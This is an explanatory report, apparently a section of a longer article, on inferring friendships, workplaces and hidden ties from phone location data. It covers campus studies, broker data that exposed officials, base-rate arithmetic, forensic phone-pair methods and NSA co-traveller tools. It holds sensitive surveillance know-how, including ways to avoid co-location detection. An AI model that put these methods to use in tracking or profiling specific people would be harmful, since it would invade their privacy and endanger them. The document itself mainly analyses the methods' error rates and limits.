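2. **Describe the pair.** The software notes how long each encounter lasted, how strong the signal was, how much time passed between encounters and how many there were. The eavesdropper adds the type of place.
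3. **Learn what is typical.** The software studies about 30% of the pairs, whose relationships the researchers knew from a survey and the course register. It estimates, for instance, how common a 40-minute encounter is between friends, between classmates and between everyone else.
4. **Choose a label.** For a new pair, it multiplies the probabilities of everything it observed, once for each label, and picks the label with the highest product. If "friends" and "classmates" come out close together, the pair gets both.

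Friends met more often than other pairs. Classmates had longer encounters, mostly in classrooms. Of the 3,160 possible pairs, 25% were classmates and only 2% were friends. The precision figures below follow from those shares.

| | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider, classmates | 56% | 18% | 51% |
| Insider, friends | 84% | 27% | 6% |
| Eavesdropper, friends | 74% | 53% | 3% |

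The insider identified five out of six friendships, but 94% of the pairs it labelled as friends were not friends. The eavesdropper, which here counted people as together only within 5 to 10 metres, was hardly better than picking pairs at random. Primault and colleagues summarize the study as 60% true positives and 20% false positives. At those rates, about half of the pairs reported as classmates would be classmates, compared with about 6% of the pairs reported as friends.

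Many pairs are wrongly labeled friends partly because step 4 ignores how rare friends are. Pairs with neither tie outnumbered pairs of friends by about 36 to 1, so the evidence should be at least 36 times more probable for friends than for unconnected pairs before "friends" becomes the better guess. The software instead favors "friends" over "unconnected" when the evidence is more probable for friends by any margin.

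Multiplying the probabilities also exaggerates the evidence. If each of 50 encounters is only 10% more likely between friends than between other pairs, the product favours friendship by a factor of 117. But two students with the same lunch hour will have much the same encounter every day, so their 50 encounters are closer to one piece of evidence than to 50.

The eavesdropper did much better after the researchers sorted the students into communities, clusters of people who were often near each other. At the 5-metre limit, its false-positive rate for friends fell to between a third and a quarter of the earlier rate, while recall stayed about the same. That would raise the precision for friends to roughly 8–10%. Without the community step, the eavesdropper was not better than an insider at inferring friendships, although according to the paper's abstract an eavesdropper infers relationship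 types better.

Other studies report higher figures that are hard to interpret. Primault and colleagues cite a decision tree by Wang and others that uses the length of a meeting, the activity (home, work or leisure) and the distance between the people, and had a success rate above 85%. How good that rate is depends on the mix of relationships among the pairs tested. On the Swiss campus, a program that always answered "neither friends nor classmates" would have been right about 73% of the time.

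In their study of advertisers, Wang, Chen and colleagues found that 97 of 145 popular Android apps sent out private data such as locations and contact lists. They then followed ten volunteers for a month and could infer over 90% of their relationships from data of this kind. Ten people form only 45 pairs, and the 90% is the share of real relationships found, so it doesn't count false ones. They also simulated the same leaks for over 500 people, using real movements from Eagle's MIT data and from Foursquare. Three weeks of data were enough to infer about 90% of colleague relationships at the university and over 95% of friendships in the city. Friendships did better even though the volunteers met their friends irregularly, probably because of the bias of check-in data described earlier.

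### Groups are more than sets of pairs

Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla all meet together ten times. Now suppose instead that each pair meets ten times without the third person. Every pair has ten meetings in both cases, so a list of pair scores can't distinguish one group of friends from three separate friendships.

Sekara, Stopczynski and Lehmann (2015), in *Fundamental structures of dynamic social networks*, found groups directly in the Bluetooth records of the Copenhagen students. They divided time into five-minute slices. Within a slice, phones that detected each other form a cluster, and a person can be in only one cluster. Over a whole day the clusters overlap and merge, which is why earlier researchers needed complicated algorithms to find communities. With five-minute slices, the groups are visible with almost no calculation.

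The next step links similar clusters in consecutive slices. A chain of linked clusters is a *gathering*, such as a dinner or a study session, and people can come and go while it lasts. To identify its *core* members, the researchers calculated what share of the gathering each person attended and looked for the largest gap. If five people attended 100%, 95%, 90%, 20% and 10% of an evening, the largest gap is between 90% and 20%, so the first three are the core. The other two may be acquaintances who stopped to say hello, or strangers at the next table.

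Of the 7,320 communities that the researchers found in this way, 97.6% had a clear core. The test was fairly lenient, because the gap only had to be one standard deviation larger than the average gap in random data. Stronger evidence that a core behaves as a unit comes from a month of data that Sekara and colleagues hadn't used to find the cores. When two members of a three-person core were together on an evening, night or weekend, the third arrived within an hour in close to half of the cases. Among three people who were linked by ordinary meetings on some day, the third arrived less than 10% of the time.

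A single gathering is much weaker evidence. The researchers simulated people moving at random and got gatherings of realistic sizes and durations over a single day, but the simulation couldn't reproduce the same people gathering again in later weeks.

Members of the cores also called and texted more than usual in the hours before they met, especially at weekends, when no timetable brought them together. This could help to separate friends from people who merely keep the same hours. Wang, Chen and colleagues' definition of a "social community" includes people who eat in the same restaurant every Tuesday, even if they have never spoken.

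This method would be hard to use on a whole city for two reasons. It groups people in chains, so if Anna is near Ben and Ben is near Carla, all three are in one gathering even if Anna and Carla are out of each other's range. This did little harm in Copenhagen, where the data covered only about 1,000 phones, but if every phone were included, a chain could link all the passengers on a crowded train. The method also needs a record every five minutes, which commercial location data rarely provide.

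Group size affects pair scores too. Brown and colleagues examined a year of billing records from over a million phone users in Portugal and found that two friends tended to meet in places new to them, while larger groups met in familiar ones. The diversity score would therefore tend to underestimate the tie between friends who meet mainly in a group that always goes to the same bar.

### Who works where

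An employer is much easier to infer than a friendship, because a phone that spends every weekday in a known building probably belongs to someone who works there. The software only has to compare the phone's locations with a map, so it doesn't need data from a second phone or a pair score.

In 2024, reporters from the German news site netzpolitik.org and the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk showed that phone location data can reveal who works at sensitive government sites. A US data broker gave them a free sample of 3.6 billion locations in Germany, covering about two months. They found devices that regularly visited ministries, military bases and intelligence sites, followed them home and identified some of the owners, including a senior ministry official who dealt with security and an employee of a German intelligence service. *Anyone Can Buy Data Tracking U.S. Soldiers and Spies* (Cameron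 and Mehrotra, 2024), which reports a joint investigation with *Wired*, describes how the same data showed American personnel moving between their homes, their children's schools and Büchel air base, which reportedly stores US nuclear weapons. According to Lawfare, the investigation counted 38,474 locations from up to 189 devices inside the base.

A follow-up in Brussels, *Targeting the EU*, used two free samples with 278 million locations in Belgium:

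| Site | Locations | Devices | Locations per device |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission headquarters | about 2,000 | 264 | 8 |
| European Parliament | about 5,800 | 756 | 8 |
| NATO headquarters | 9,600 | 543 | 18 |

Some of these devices, including some of the 756 in the Parliament, presumably belonged to visitors. But the reporters found the home addresses of five people who work or have worked for the EU, three of them in senior positions. They looked at where each phone spent most of its time, then checked doorbell signs, telephone directories and websites. Two of the five confirmed that the data showed their homes, workplaces and movements.

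The last column shows why presence at a site is easier to establish than a tie between two people there. The samples covered a few weeks in each of two years. Eight locations per device in that time can be enough to place someone in the building, but two colleagues who share an office would rarely have locations recorded in the same quarter of an hour. The reporters also warn that brokers sometimes make a dataset look larger by adding fake advertising IDs to real locations. This matters little for deciding whether somebody's phone was in the building, but it could badly distort a co-location analysis, because if one person's locations appear under two IDs, the software will treat them as two people who are always together.

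An enemy can benefit from knowing where people work together even without knowing who is close to whom. In April 2026, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, told Congress it had received multiple threat reports about adversaries using commercial location data to target or watch its personnel. *Foreign Adversaries Are Using Commercial Location Data to Target U.S. Servicemembers* (2026), from Senator Ron Wyden's office, warns that the data can reveal where troops gather and what their routines are. By September the military had turned off advertising trackers on a range of phones and computers, according to The Straits Times' *US military turns off ad trackers on devices* (2026).

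### Teams, rank and influence

Records from inside an organization can reveal some of its formal structure. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Inferring and analysis of social networks using RFID check-in data in China*, used 9.1 million card payments by 17,795 students in a university's 10 canteens and 7 shops. Two students co-occurred if they paid at the same place in the same short time slot, for example five minutes. The researchers calculated how often each pair should co-occur if students turned up at random:

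$$E = \frac{n_i n_j}{M(M-1)} \sum_k L_k (L_k - 1)$$

Here n(i) and n(j) are the numbers of slots in which the two students appear, L(k) is the number of students in slot k, and M is the sum of the L(k). Busy slots contribute most to E, so E accounts for the lunch rush. The software reported a tie only if the observed number of co-occurrences was extremely unlikely to occur by chance. Because it tested 93.5 million pairs, the researchers set the limit for this probability at about 1 in 10 billion.

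Students in the same year and the same school (the equivalent of a faculty) were much more likely to have a tie, while coming from the same region made little difference. An outsider with only the payment records could probably have sorted many students by year and school. In a company, the same method might sort employees by department.

The ties need not be friendships. The formula assumes that each student could turn up in any slot, but students leave the same lecture at noon and walk to the nearest canteen. The strict limit eliminates coincidences between people with unrelated habits, but not between people with the same timetable. Liu and colleagues recognize this and call the links "social proximity ties", which can come from a relationship or from similar behaviour.

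When checked against a survey of 46 students from one college, the method found 88% of the ties, with a false-positive rate of 4%. That rate can't hold for the whole university, because it would produce over 6 million false ties among the 158 million possible pairs, and the method reported only about 279,000 ties in all. The false ties are probably concentrated among students who share a college and a timetable, as the 46 did. These are also the students whose real friendships would be most useful to identify.

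Even perfect co-location records wouldn't show who talks to whom. *Inferring colocation and conversation networks from privacy-sensitive audio* describes a study of 24 students in one graduate school cohort over an academic year. The network of who was in the same place was quite different from the network of who had conversations. The difference could be at least as large in an office, where people may sit beside one colleague all day but take advice from someone two floors up.

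Rank is even harder to infer, because a director may spend the day going from one team's meeting to another, but so may an assistant or an IT technician. Location records can sometimes help indirectly by revealing a person's name, which reporters can use to look up the job title. This is much more reliable than guessing the title from movements. One of the people in *Targeting the EU* worked in a unit under the Commission president, and the data showed where in the headquarters the office was. Informal influence has no such public record and may pass through phone calls or email, so movements are probably a poor guide to it.

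### Ties that people hide

All the scores so far come from ties that people revealed in some way, by answering a survey, adding each other on an app or phoning each other. Concealed ties are missing from these records. If two people in a test were secretly a couple and the software linked them, the researchers would count the link as a false association.

Phone location data can reveal relationships that people hide from others. The broker data contained visits to brothels, which the visitors presumably kept secret at home. Two colleagues having an affair may tell nobody but still carry their phones to the same hotel every Thursday. Existing methods might find such a pair fairly easily, because two people who are repeatedly in the same quiet place outside working hours fit the pattern of close friends or a couple.

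It is different when people know that someone may be searching location data. They can leave their phones at home, meet rarely or meet in a crowd, and each of these defeats a different part of the method:

- **Leaving a phone at home** removes the meeting from the data and adds a false record that its owner was at home.
- **Meeting rarely** keeps the pair below the minimum number of co-locations that many methods require.
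- **Meeting in a crowd** exploits the correction for busy places. Entropy weighting gives a meeting at a busy station almost no weight, and a method that gave it more would also report countless commuters.

None of the studies discussed here asked people to conceal a relationship and then tried to find it, so they don't show how much concealment would reduce recall. In the closest test, Backes and colleagues randomly deleted check-ins, and their method still worked fairly well. That result can't be used to predict the effect of deliberate concealment, because people who are hiding something choose which records to remove. If two people have 2,000 records each and meet 20 times, deleting a random 80% of each person's records still leaves about one shared meeting on average. If they instead leave both phones at home for those meetings, they lose only 1% of their records, but none of the meetings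 is recorded.

A method that compares people's overall movement patterns, such as walk2friends, could still report the pair, but it would score strangers with the same habits just as highly.

Bilogrevic and colleagues suggest that a phone could change its Wi-Fi address every day, which would leave an eavesdropper a few hours of data to learn from instead of four months. They also suggest that phones that meet could all stop transmitting for a while and resume with new addresses, so that nobody could tell which was which. This works better when more phones take part.

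### Missing records and silent phones

If people can avoid being recorded together, the absence of a recorded meeting is weak evidence that they don't know each other. Its strength depends on the data. In Copenhagen, 27% of Facebook friends had no recorded meeting in March 2014, while about 63% of all pairs had none in February. A month without a recorded meeting therefore cuts the odds of a Facebook friendship by a little more than half, even with phones that scanned for each other every five minutes.

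App data capture almost none of the evidence. Suppose each of two friends' phones records a usable location at one in ten of their meetings, independently of the other. Both phones then do so at one meeting in a hundred on average, so after 50 meetings there is still a 61% chance that the data contain no co-location.

An investigator might look instead for phones that go silent at the same time, on the theory that people switch them off before a secret meeting. But phones also go silent because of an empty battery, a tunnel, a flight or an app that stopped running. In commercial data, most phones are silent most of the time, and a phone that is off looks the same as one whose apps are sending nothing.

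Even if an operator's records showed exactly when each phone goes silent, a search for matching silences would return many strangers along with any accomplice. Suppose a city has a million phones, and each goes silent once a day at a random moment in 16 waking hours. Any two phones would fall silent in the same five-minute slot on about one day in 192. On any given day, about 5,200 other phones would match a suspect's by chance. Over 30 days, around 500 would match on three or more days.

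The same coincidence is stronger evidence if an investigator already suspects two particular people. Under these assumptions, two unconnected phones have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of matching three or more times in the month. But people don't switch off their phones at random. They do it at bedtime, at the cinema or when a flight boards, so strangers with similar routines will match far more often. Secure workplaces are an extreme case. The Belgian military, for instance, often forbids personal devices on its sites, so a whole shift may switch off their phones at the gate within a few minutes of each other every working day. That pattern could reveal where they work, but it isn't evidence of a concealed relationship between any two of them.

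## False associations in large populations

A method that works well on a campus can produce almost nothing but false associations in a city. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of people. A town of 10,000 has about 50 million pairs, and a city of a million has about 500 billion. But people in the city don't know 100 times as many others as people in the town, so the number of real ties grows roughly in proportion to the population, and they make up a smaller share of all pairs.

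Other large networks are just as sparse. In *Limitations and Alternatives for the Evaluation of Large-scale Link Prediction*, Garcia-Gasulla, Ayguadé and colleagues (2016) compared nine of them, including networks of linked web pages and encyclopedia entries. Between about 1 in 11,000 and about 1 in 2.2 million of the possible links in each network existed. They note that real networks averaging more than 50 links per member are hard to find, even among those with billions of members.

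### Precision and the base rate

Suppose a population has N pairs and a share b of them are tied. A method with recall r and false-positive rate f will report rbN real ties and f(1−b)N false ones. N cancels out of the precision:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{rb}{rb + f(1-b)}$$

This is Bayes' rule. It is easier to use in the form of odds:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{r}{f} \times \frac{b}{1-b}$$

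The last factor is the prior odds that a random pair is tied, before anyone looks at the location data. The factor r/f is the likelihood ratio of a report. A method with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1% has a likelihood ratio of 80 for any population size, but the prior odds it multiplies get smaller as the population grows.

The table applies this method to populations in which everyone has 10 ties.

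| People | Real ties reported per person | False ties reported per person | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 8 | 10 | 45% |
| 10,000 | 8 | 100 | 7% |
| 1,000,000 | 8 | 10,000 | 0.08% |

### The Los Angeles data

The walk2friends data show how this works out with a real method. The 30,679 Los Angeles users whom Backes and colleagues studied form about 470.6 million pairs, of which 129,004, or 1 in about 3,650, followed each other. If someone scored every pair at the threshold that the researchers highlight (80% recall, 34% false positives), the result would be:

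| | Friends | Not friends | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method reports a tie | 103,000 | 159,955,000 | 160,058,000 |
| Method reports no tie | 26,000 | 310,501,000 | 310,527,000 |
| Total | 129,000 | 470,456,000 | 470,585,000 |

The precision is about 0.06%, or one real friendship in every 1,550 reported. A reported pair is still 2.35 times as likely to be friends as a random pair. But for half of the reports to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 34% to about 0.02% with no loss of recall.

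This calculation gives more false pairs than a sensible user of the method would get. Backes and colleagues chose the threshold to illustrate the method's performance in their test, and anyone searching a whole city would choose a stricter one. Some of the 160 million "false" pairs also know each other but don't follow each other on Instagram. But even if every user knew 100 of the others and the method found 80 of them, it would still report about 10,400 strangers per person, and its precision would be under 1%.

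Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues describe the same problem with missing links in Wikipedia, where an editor may later add a link that was counted as a wrong prediction. They suggest that the only faithful way to measure precision is to check a large sample of the reported links by hand, which for friendships would mean asking people whether they are friends.

The Los Angeles figures also explain why small studies look so much better. The fraternity's base rate was about 23% because its members had joined the same club, not because the sample was small. A random sample of 48 people from the Los Angeles data would probably not include a single pair of friends.

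### Balanced test sets

On test sets with as many strangers as friends, like those of Backes and colleagues, the highlighted threshold gives a precision of 0.8/(0.8 + 0.34), or 70%. On the whole dataset, its precision is 0.06%.

Balanced tests are standard in link prediction, which tries to find missing connections in networks. *Attribute-Enhanced Similarity Ranking for Sparse Link Prediction* (2024) criticizes this practice and compares the real task to finding a needle in a haystack, because even the best candidates are more likely to be unconnected than connected. *Evaluating Link Prediction Methods* (2015) points out that leaving unconnected pairs out of a test removes false positives and inflates precision. The same objection probably applies to the average precision of about 0.9 that the newest neural methods reach on check-in data.

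Backes and colleagues didn't score all of the almost one billion pairs in New York because doing so is laborious and the AUC doesn't depend on how many strangers are in the test. But because the AUC doesn't depend on that number, it can't show when a population has so many strangers that false associations become a problem.

Another weakness of the AUC is that it gives useless thresholds the same weight as useful ones. The AUC is the area under a curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold loosens. In Los Angeles, any threshold with a false-positive rate above 0.03% gives a precision below one half, even with perfect recall. More than 99.9% of the curve's width therefore consists of thresholds too loose to be useful in a search for ties.

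Two hypothetical methods with the same AUC can differ greatly in how many of their reports are right. Method A gives 60% of pairs of friends a higher score than any pair of strangers and scores the other 40% no differently from strangers, so its AUC is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. It could identify about 77,000 pairs of friends in Los Angeles without a mistake. Method B also has an AUC of 0.8, but it gets there by fairly consistently scoring friends slightly higher than strangers. It may have no threshold at which most of its reports are right.

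A balanced test can still be useful if it is large enough, because one can use its recall and false-positive rate to calculate the precision at a realistic base rate. But measuring a very low false-positive rate requires many unconnected pairs. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below the roughly 0.02% that Los Angeles requires, a method would have to classify nearly 14,000 random unconnected pairs without error.

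### Narrowing the search

An investigator may care only about one suspect's ties, which reduces the search from 470.6 million pairs to 30,678. The precision stays the same, because the numbers of real friends and strangers in the search fall in the same proportion. At the Los Angeles threshold, the search would return an average of about 7 real friends and 10,400 strangers per person.

Other evidence can make a report more likely to be right. Suppose the police have a list of 50 people drawn from bank transfers and witness statements, and 5 of them work with the suspect. The same method would report 4 of the 5 and about 15 of the other 45, so 21% of its reports would be right. That is about twice the rate from picking names on the list at random, but most of the improvement over searching the whole city comes from the list.

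*A survey of results on mobile phone datasets analysis* describes a study in which researchers predicted which phone customers would start to call each other, using both the similarity of their movements and their closeness in the existing call network. The predictions had an average precision of 75% and a recall of 66%. Much of that precision probably comes from the call network, since people who share contacts are far more likely to call each other than two random customers.

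Raising the threshold increases precision but loses most of the ties. The one published data point for Los Angeles allows a rough estimate of this tradeoff, assuming the scores of friends and strangers follow bell curves of the same width.

| False-positive rate | Recall | Real ties reported | False ties reported | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34% | 80% | 103,000 | 160 million | 0.06% |
| 1% | 14% | 18,000 | 4.7 million | 0.4% |
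| 0.1% | 3% | 4,300 | 470,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.7% | 900 | 47,000 | 1.8% |

The real figures are probably better than this at strict thresholds, because some couples go everywhere together and would score far higher than a bell curve predicts. Very strong evidence can also overcome a low base rate, as five shared cells did on Flickr, but few pairs have evidence that strong.

Galbraith (2019) measured the same trade-off on a related task, recognizing whether two sets of geotagged tweets came from the same account. Tightening the cut-off reduced the false-positive rate from 2.8% to 0.4% and the recall from 73% to 42%, which raised the likelihood ratio from 26 to about 106. Even a method that separated friends from strangers that well would have a precision of only about 3% in Los Angeles. The 0.4% is also uncertain because it represents one false positive among 250 pairs of different people.

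Likelihood ratios from independent pieces of evidence multiply. Ten independent sources, each as weak as the Los Angeles method, would together have a ratio of about 5,200, enough to make a tie more likely than not. But even two independent sources are hard to find. GPS, Wi-Fi and number-plate records of two neighbours will all agree because the neighbours live on the same street, so multiplying the three ratios counts that one fact three times.

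### Neighbours, colleagues and commuters

The calculations so far treat all strangers as equally likely to be reported, but most strangers in a city never meet and are easy to rule out. *IMPACT*, a study of Wi-Fi records from university campuses, found that in most of its datasets a device encountered an average of only 2% to 6% of all users within 30 days. A method that requires a meeting therefore rejects most pairs, and its false associations are between strangers who go to the same places at the same times.

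Suppose a suspect lives in a city of a million people, about 500 of whom share the suspect's apartment block or office building. The software wrongly reports 30% of these 500 as associates, but only 0.01% of everyone else. It therefore reports 150 false associations among the neighbours and colleagues and 100 in the rest of the city. The overall false-positive rate is just 0.025%, but if the suspect has 10 real ties and the software finds 8, then 8 of the 258 reported associations are real, a precision of 3%.

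A test on 1,000 random residents would probably show no errors, because most likely none of them would be a neighbour or colleague of the suspect.

False associations with neighbours and colleagues are also hard to disprove. More location data won't help, because the routine that caused the error repeats every day. Call records may not help either. In Andorra, the strangers who met most often were also closer to each other in the call network, so an investigator who looks for a mutual acquaintance may well find one, such as the receptionist in a building where both strangers work.

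### Chains of contacts

Errors compound when an analyst moves from a person's contacts to the contacts of those contacts. Suppose the software reports links between Anna and Ben and between Ben and Carla, and 31% of its reports are right, as in Eagle's study. If the errors are independent, the probability that both links are real is 0.31 × 0.31, or about 10%. For three links, it is about 3%.

The number of people involved also grows. If the software reports 10 contacts for everyone, Anna has 10 reported contacts and up to 100 reported contacts of contacts. About 3 of the 10 direct links and about 10 of the 100 chains would be real. The 10% is an average, and the chance would be lower if Ben lived in a large apartment block, where his links to both women could easily be false. Even a chain of two real ties shows only that Anna and Carla both know Ben.

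Chains of contacts would be meaningless at the highlighted Los Angeles threshold. The software links each person to a third of all the others, so if the links were spread evenly, any two users would share roughly 3,500 reported contacts.

### Estimating chance meetings

A *null model* is a calculation of how often two unconnected people would meet by chance. Researchers can remove some false associations by comparing it with the real data.

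A simple null model is a shuffled copy of the data. In *Physical co-presence of workers is linked with the evolution of interfirm networks*, Chen, Inoue and colleagues (2026) inferred the workplaces of people in Tokyo from more than 300,000 phones. They divided the city into hexagons with sides of about 76 metres and measured how often workers from two hexagons were in the same place in the same half hour. Then they moved each worker's whole day of location data to a different date and measured again, repeating this 100 times. The shift separates two people who arranged to meet at a café at noon on a Tuesday, but two people who both go there at noon every day still coincide.

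For the median pair of hexagons, the real meeting probability was 1.61 times the shuffled one, so shared routines alone would produce about 62% of the meetings. The remaining 38% includes planned meetings, but also anything else that brings strangers to one place on a particular date, such as a trade fair.

Meetings in Tokyo did correlate with business ties. The researchers compared them with records of trade among 196,317 firms. When the meeting probability between two hexagons doubled, the odds of a trading relationship between them rose by 1.4%. This held in every year they examined, and when they gave less weight to crowded places. An effect that small can matter to an economist studying a whole city, but it is almost no help in judging whether two particular firms do business.

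*The structured backbone of temporal social ties* (Kobayashi, Takaguchi and Barrat, 2018) uses a formula instead of shuffling. The method divides the data into time slots and estimates an activity level between 0 and 1 for each person. If people met at random, two people with activities a and a′ would meet in any given slot with probability aa′. The number of meetings over many slots would follow a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in repeated tosses of a biased coin. A tie counts as significant if the pair met more often than this distribution can plausibly explain.

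For example, over 200 slots, two very sociable people with activities of 0.3 would meet about 18 times by chance, and they have a 6% chance of meeting at least 25 times. Two quiet people with activities of 0.05 would meet 0.5 times on average, and they have only about a 0.2% chance of meeting at least four times. Four meetings between the quiet people are therefore better evidence of a tie than 25 between the sociable ones.

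A significance test needs a very strict threshold when it covers so many pairs. With a threshold of 1%, the test will report 4.7 million of the Los Angeles pairs by chance, even if the null model is exactly right. The usual correction divides the threshold by the number of pairs, which reduces 5% to about 1 in 9 billion, close to the threshold Liu and colleagues used for the Chinese canteen data. A hundred shuffles can't show that something is that unlikely, so a formula is more practical for a single pair in a city.

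The larger difficulty is choosing which random model to compare the data with. Kobayashi and colleagues tested their method on people who wore contact sensors in two schools, an office and a hospital ward. Where the data had clear groups, such as school classes, the significant ties were mostly within them. Like Liu and colleagues' formula, Kobayashi's model assumes that anyone can meet anyone, so two classmates who dislike each other may still pass the test because they share a room all day. The researchers suggest adding group labels to the model. An analyst could then test whether two pupils meet more often than classmates usually do, but only if the analyst already knows which class each pupil is in.

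Other null models are based on the shape of the network. *Group Mobility* (2015) uses RECAST, which compares the real contacts with randomly generated networks. It measures how regularly two people meet and how many contacts they share, then discards pairs that look random. This may remove fellow passengers who meet once, but colleagues would probably remain because they meet regularly and share many contacts.

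### Likelihood ratios in forensic work

Forensic scientists face a similar problem when police want to know who used an anonymous "burner" phone. A suspect may have carried it with a personal phone, so that the two were always in the same place. The scientists report a likelihood ratio rather than a yes or no, and the court combines it with the other evidence. *Tutorial for Bayesian forensic likelihood ratio* (2013) explains this division for DNA, where the ratio represents the laboratory's contribution and the prior odds represent everything else.

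Bosma, Dalm and colleagues (2021), in *Establishing phone-pair co-usage by comparing mobility patterns*, developed a method for this at the Netherlands Forensic Institute. It works on one day of cell-tower records at a time:

1. **Find the switches.** A switch is a record from one phone followed directly by a record from the other.
2. **Score each switch.** The software uses the distance between the two towers, the time between the records and the speed that someone would have needed to get from one to the other.
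3. **Score the day.** A second model combines the switch scores into one number.
4. **Convert the number into a likelihood ratio.** The software compares how common this number is among phones that one person carried and among phones that different people carried.

The researchers needed examples for step 4, so 18 institute employees each carried three phones on three different networks for at least a week. The team then checked the method on the ordinary phone records of 22 volunteers.

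They measured its performance with the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr:

$$C_{llr} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\text{mean}_{\text{same}}\log_2\left(1+\frac{1}{LR}\right) + \text{mean}_{\text{diff}}\log_2(1+LR)\right]$$

The first average covers phones with the same user, and the second covers phones with different users. A perfect method scores 0, and one that always gives a ratio of 1, which provides no information, scores 1. The score penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The penalty for a ratio of 57 is 0.03 if one person carried both phones and 5.9 if not.

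The method scored 0.47 on both the employees and the volunteers. Its likelihood ratios ranged on average from 1/78 to 57, and it rarely gave strong evidence for the wrong answer. But if any of a million phones in a city could be the match, a ratio of 57 gives only about a 1 in 17,500 chance that a particular phone is the right one. If other evidence has reduced the possible users to ten equally likely people, the same ratio gives an 86% chance.

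Bosma and colleagues suggest that the method could also show whether two people, each with their own phone, were travelling together. This also limits its original use, because a couple on a road trip produce records much like those of one person with two phones. If used to infer relationships, the method would show only that two phones moved together. The phones of commuters on the same train would also get a high ratio, partly because the method ignores how common a journey is.

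Error rates also depend on where people live. Galbraith (2020), in *Statistical Methods for the Forensic Analysis of User-Event Data*, calculated likelihood ratios for geotagged tweets from consecutive months, to see whether they came from the same account. With a ratio above 1 counted as a match, the results were:

| Region | Recall | False-positive rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange County, California | 38% | 3.8% | 0.85 |
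| Manhattan | 28.5% | 8.9% | 0.77 |

The false-positive rate was more than twice as high in Manhattan, probably because so many people there use the same few square kilometres. A method tested in a suburb may therefore be much less reliable in a city centre.

A method's performance also depends on the people in its reference data. Leibbrandt (2024), in *A Robustness Analysis of Phone-Pair Co-usage Evaluation Methods using Behavioral Modeling*, simulated 100 people moving around Rotterdam and The Hague in seven ways. Bosma's method had a Cllr of 0.10 when the simulated users behaved like the people in its training data. Its Cllr rose to 4.5 when it was trained on people who stayed local and tested on users who kept one phone for home and the other for elsewhere. A Cllr above 1 means that using the method leads to worse decisions on average than having no evidence.

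Leibbrandt also tested how much it helps to multiply the results of two other methods that seemed nearly independent. One uses a single pair of records close together in time, and the other compares where the phones were used overall. The product beat both methods on only two of the seven datasets. On the other five it did worse than the better method, though it was more stable across all seven than the overall-location method.

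In these simulations, everyone moved independently. In the institute's real data, many people commuted to the same building at similar times, and the single-pair method did worse there (0.71) than in the basic simulation (0.58). Leibbrandt suggests the shared commute may be why, and expects that adding family members and coworkers to the simulation would make the test harder.

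## Use by intelligence agencies, police and data buyers

In 2012, the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, was building software to find the travelling companions of people it was watching. Strangers with shared routines were already a problem for this work. Gellman and Soltani (2013) revealed this in *NSA Tracking Cellphone Locations Worldwide, Snowden Documents Show*, using documents leaked by the former contractor Edward Snowden. They reported that the NSA gathered nearly 5 billion location records a day from at least hundreds of millions of devices. Dozier (2013), in *NSA tracks billions of cellphones daily*, misreported this as 5 billion phones, which would have been most of the phones on Earth. If there were 500 million devices, each left about ten records a day, so the NSA's data probably had long gaps.

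### The NSA's co-traveller tools

An internal survey from October 2012, NSA's *Summary of DNR and DNI Co-Travel Analytics* (2012), covers about a dozen tools. Some were already on analysts' desktops and others were still in testing. Analysts could also do the basic search by hand:

1. Look up which cell towers the target's phone used, and when.
2. Find the other phones that used those towers, or others nearby, at the same times.
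3. Rank these phones by how reliably they appear alongside the target's.

The tools differed in what they counted as being together.

| Tool | Two phones are together if they were |
|---|---|
| CHALKFUN, in use in 2012 | At the same network location within a window of about an hour |
| Prototype for phone records | In the same switching area within one hour (1 point) or two hours (half a point) |
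| Prototype for internet records | In the same city on the same day |
| Sidekicks | At the same series of places, and able to reach each within 10 minutes of each other |
| Opportunity volume | Possibly in the same 1 km square in the same 15 minutes, given the routes they could have taken |

A switching area is the territory that one of an operator's exchanges serves, and it can cover a whole city. The prototype for phone records added up the points over all the areas where both phones appeared. The total isn't a probability, although the NSA describes it as indicating the probability of co-travel. If a target takes a train through five switching areas, every passenger whose phone the network records within an hour of the target's in each area gets five points, the maximum. So does a driver half an hour behind on a parallel road.

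The NSA knew about this problem. Its survey distinguishes *incidental* co-travel, in which people merely happen to move alike, from co-travel within a group that has a real connection. Several tools had a filter against coincidence:

- **Distance.** One tool ignored phones that had stayed within a radius of 20 to 50 km. This removes most neighbours and commuters, but also any accomplice who never leaves town.
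- **Speed.** Sidekicks discarded pairs who had used the same towers but would have needed an unreasonable speed to travel together.
- **Activity.** A tool for satellite phones counted how many stops two phones had in common and took into account how many stops each had made in total.
- **Ranking.** CHALKFUN's planned successor scored the candidates so that an analyst could look at only the top 10 or top 100. The list could otherwise be enormous, because every candidate overlaps with the target to some extent.

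These filters remove many coincidences, but passengers on the same train pass the first two easily. None of the descriptions mentions giving less weight to busy places, as location entropy does, and the survey warns that CHALKFUN's successor was sensitive to dense areas. The survey also advises against discarding everyone who looks incidental, since the analysts may not know about the relationship. It suggests looking for further evidence, such as calls between the two people or a habit of switching phones off. Australia's signals intelligence agency, which had its own tool in the survey, planned to search for phones that were switched off just before two routes converged. Strangers' phones also go silent at the same time, so this search would also have produced false matches.

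The survey gives no miss rate or false-alarm rate for any of the tools. The Australian agency tested its tool on 16 billion location records and found more candidates by following whole routes than by looking only at common meeting places, but more candidates does not necessarily mean more real companions. Another tool, for spotting people who followed US personnel abroad, had only been run on made-up data. The survey ends by proposing that an organization with no stake in the outcome compare all the tools on one dataset with ground truth. That would have been the right test, and it is odd that the survey proposed it after one of the tools was already in use.

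### SKYNET

The best-known NSA error rates come from a program that looked for a type of person instead of a tie between two people. NSA's *SKYNET*, a set of slides from June 2012, describes an attempt to find couriers for al-Qaeda's leaders. The researchers started with the phones of seven known couriers and looked for phones used in similar ways among about 55 million that had been seen in Pakistan and never outside Pakistan and Afghanistan. They deliberately ignored who had called the known couriers. One useful clue was the number of different cells a phone used, since couriers travel more than most people.

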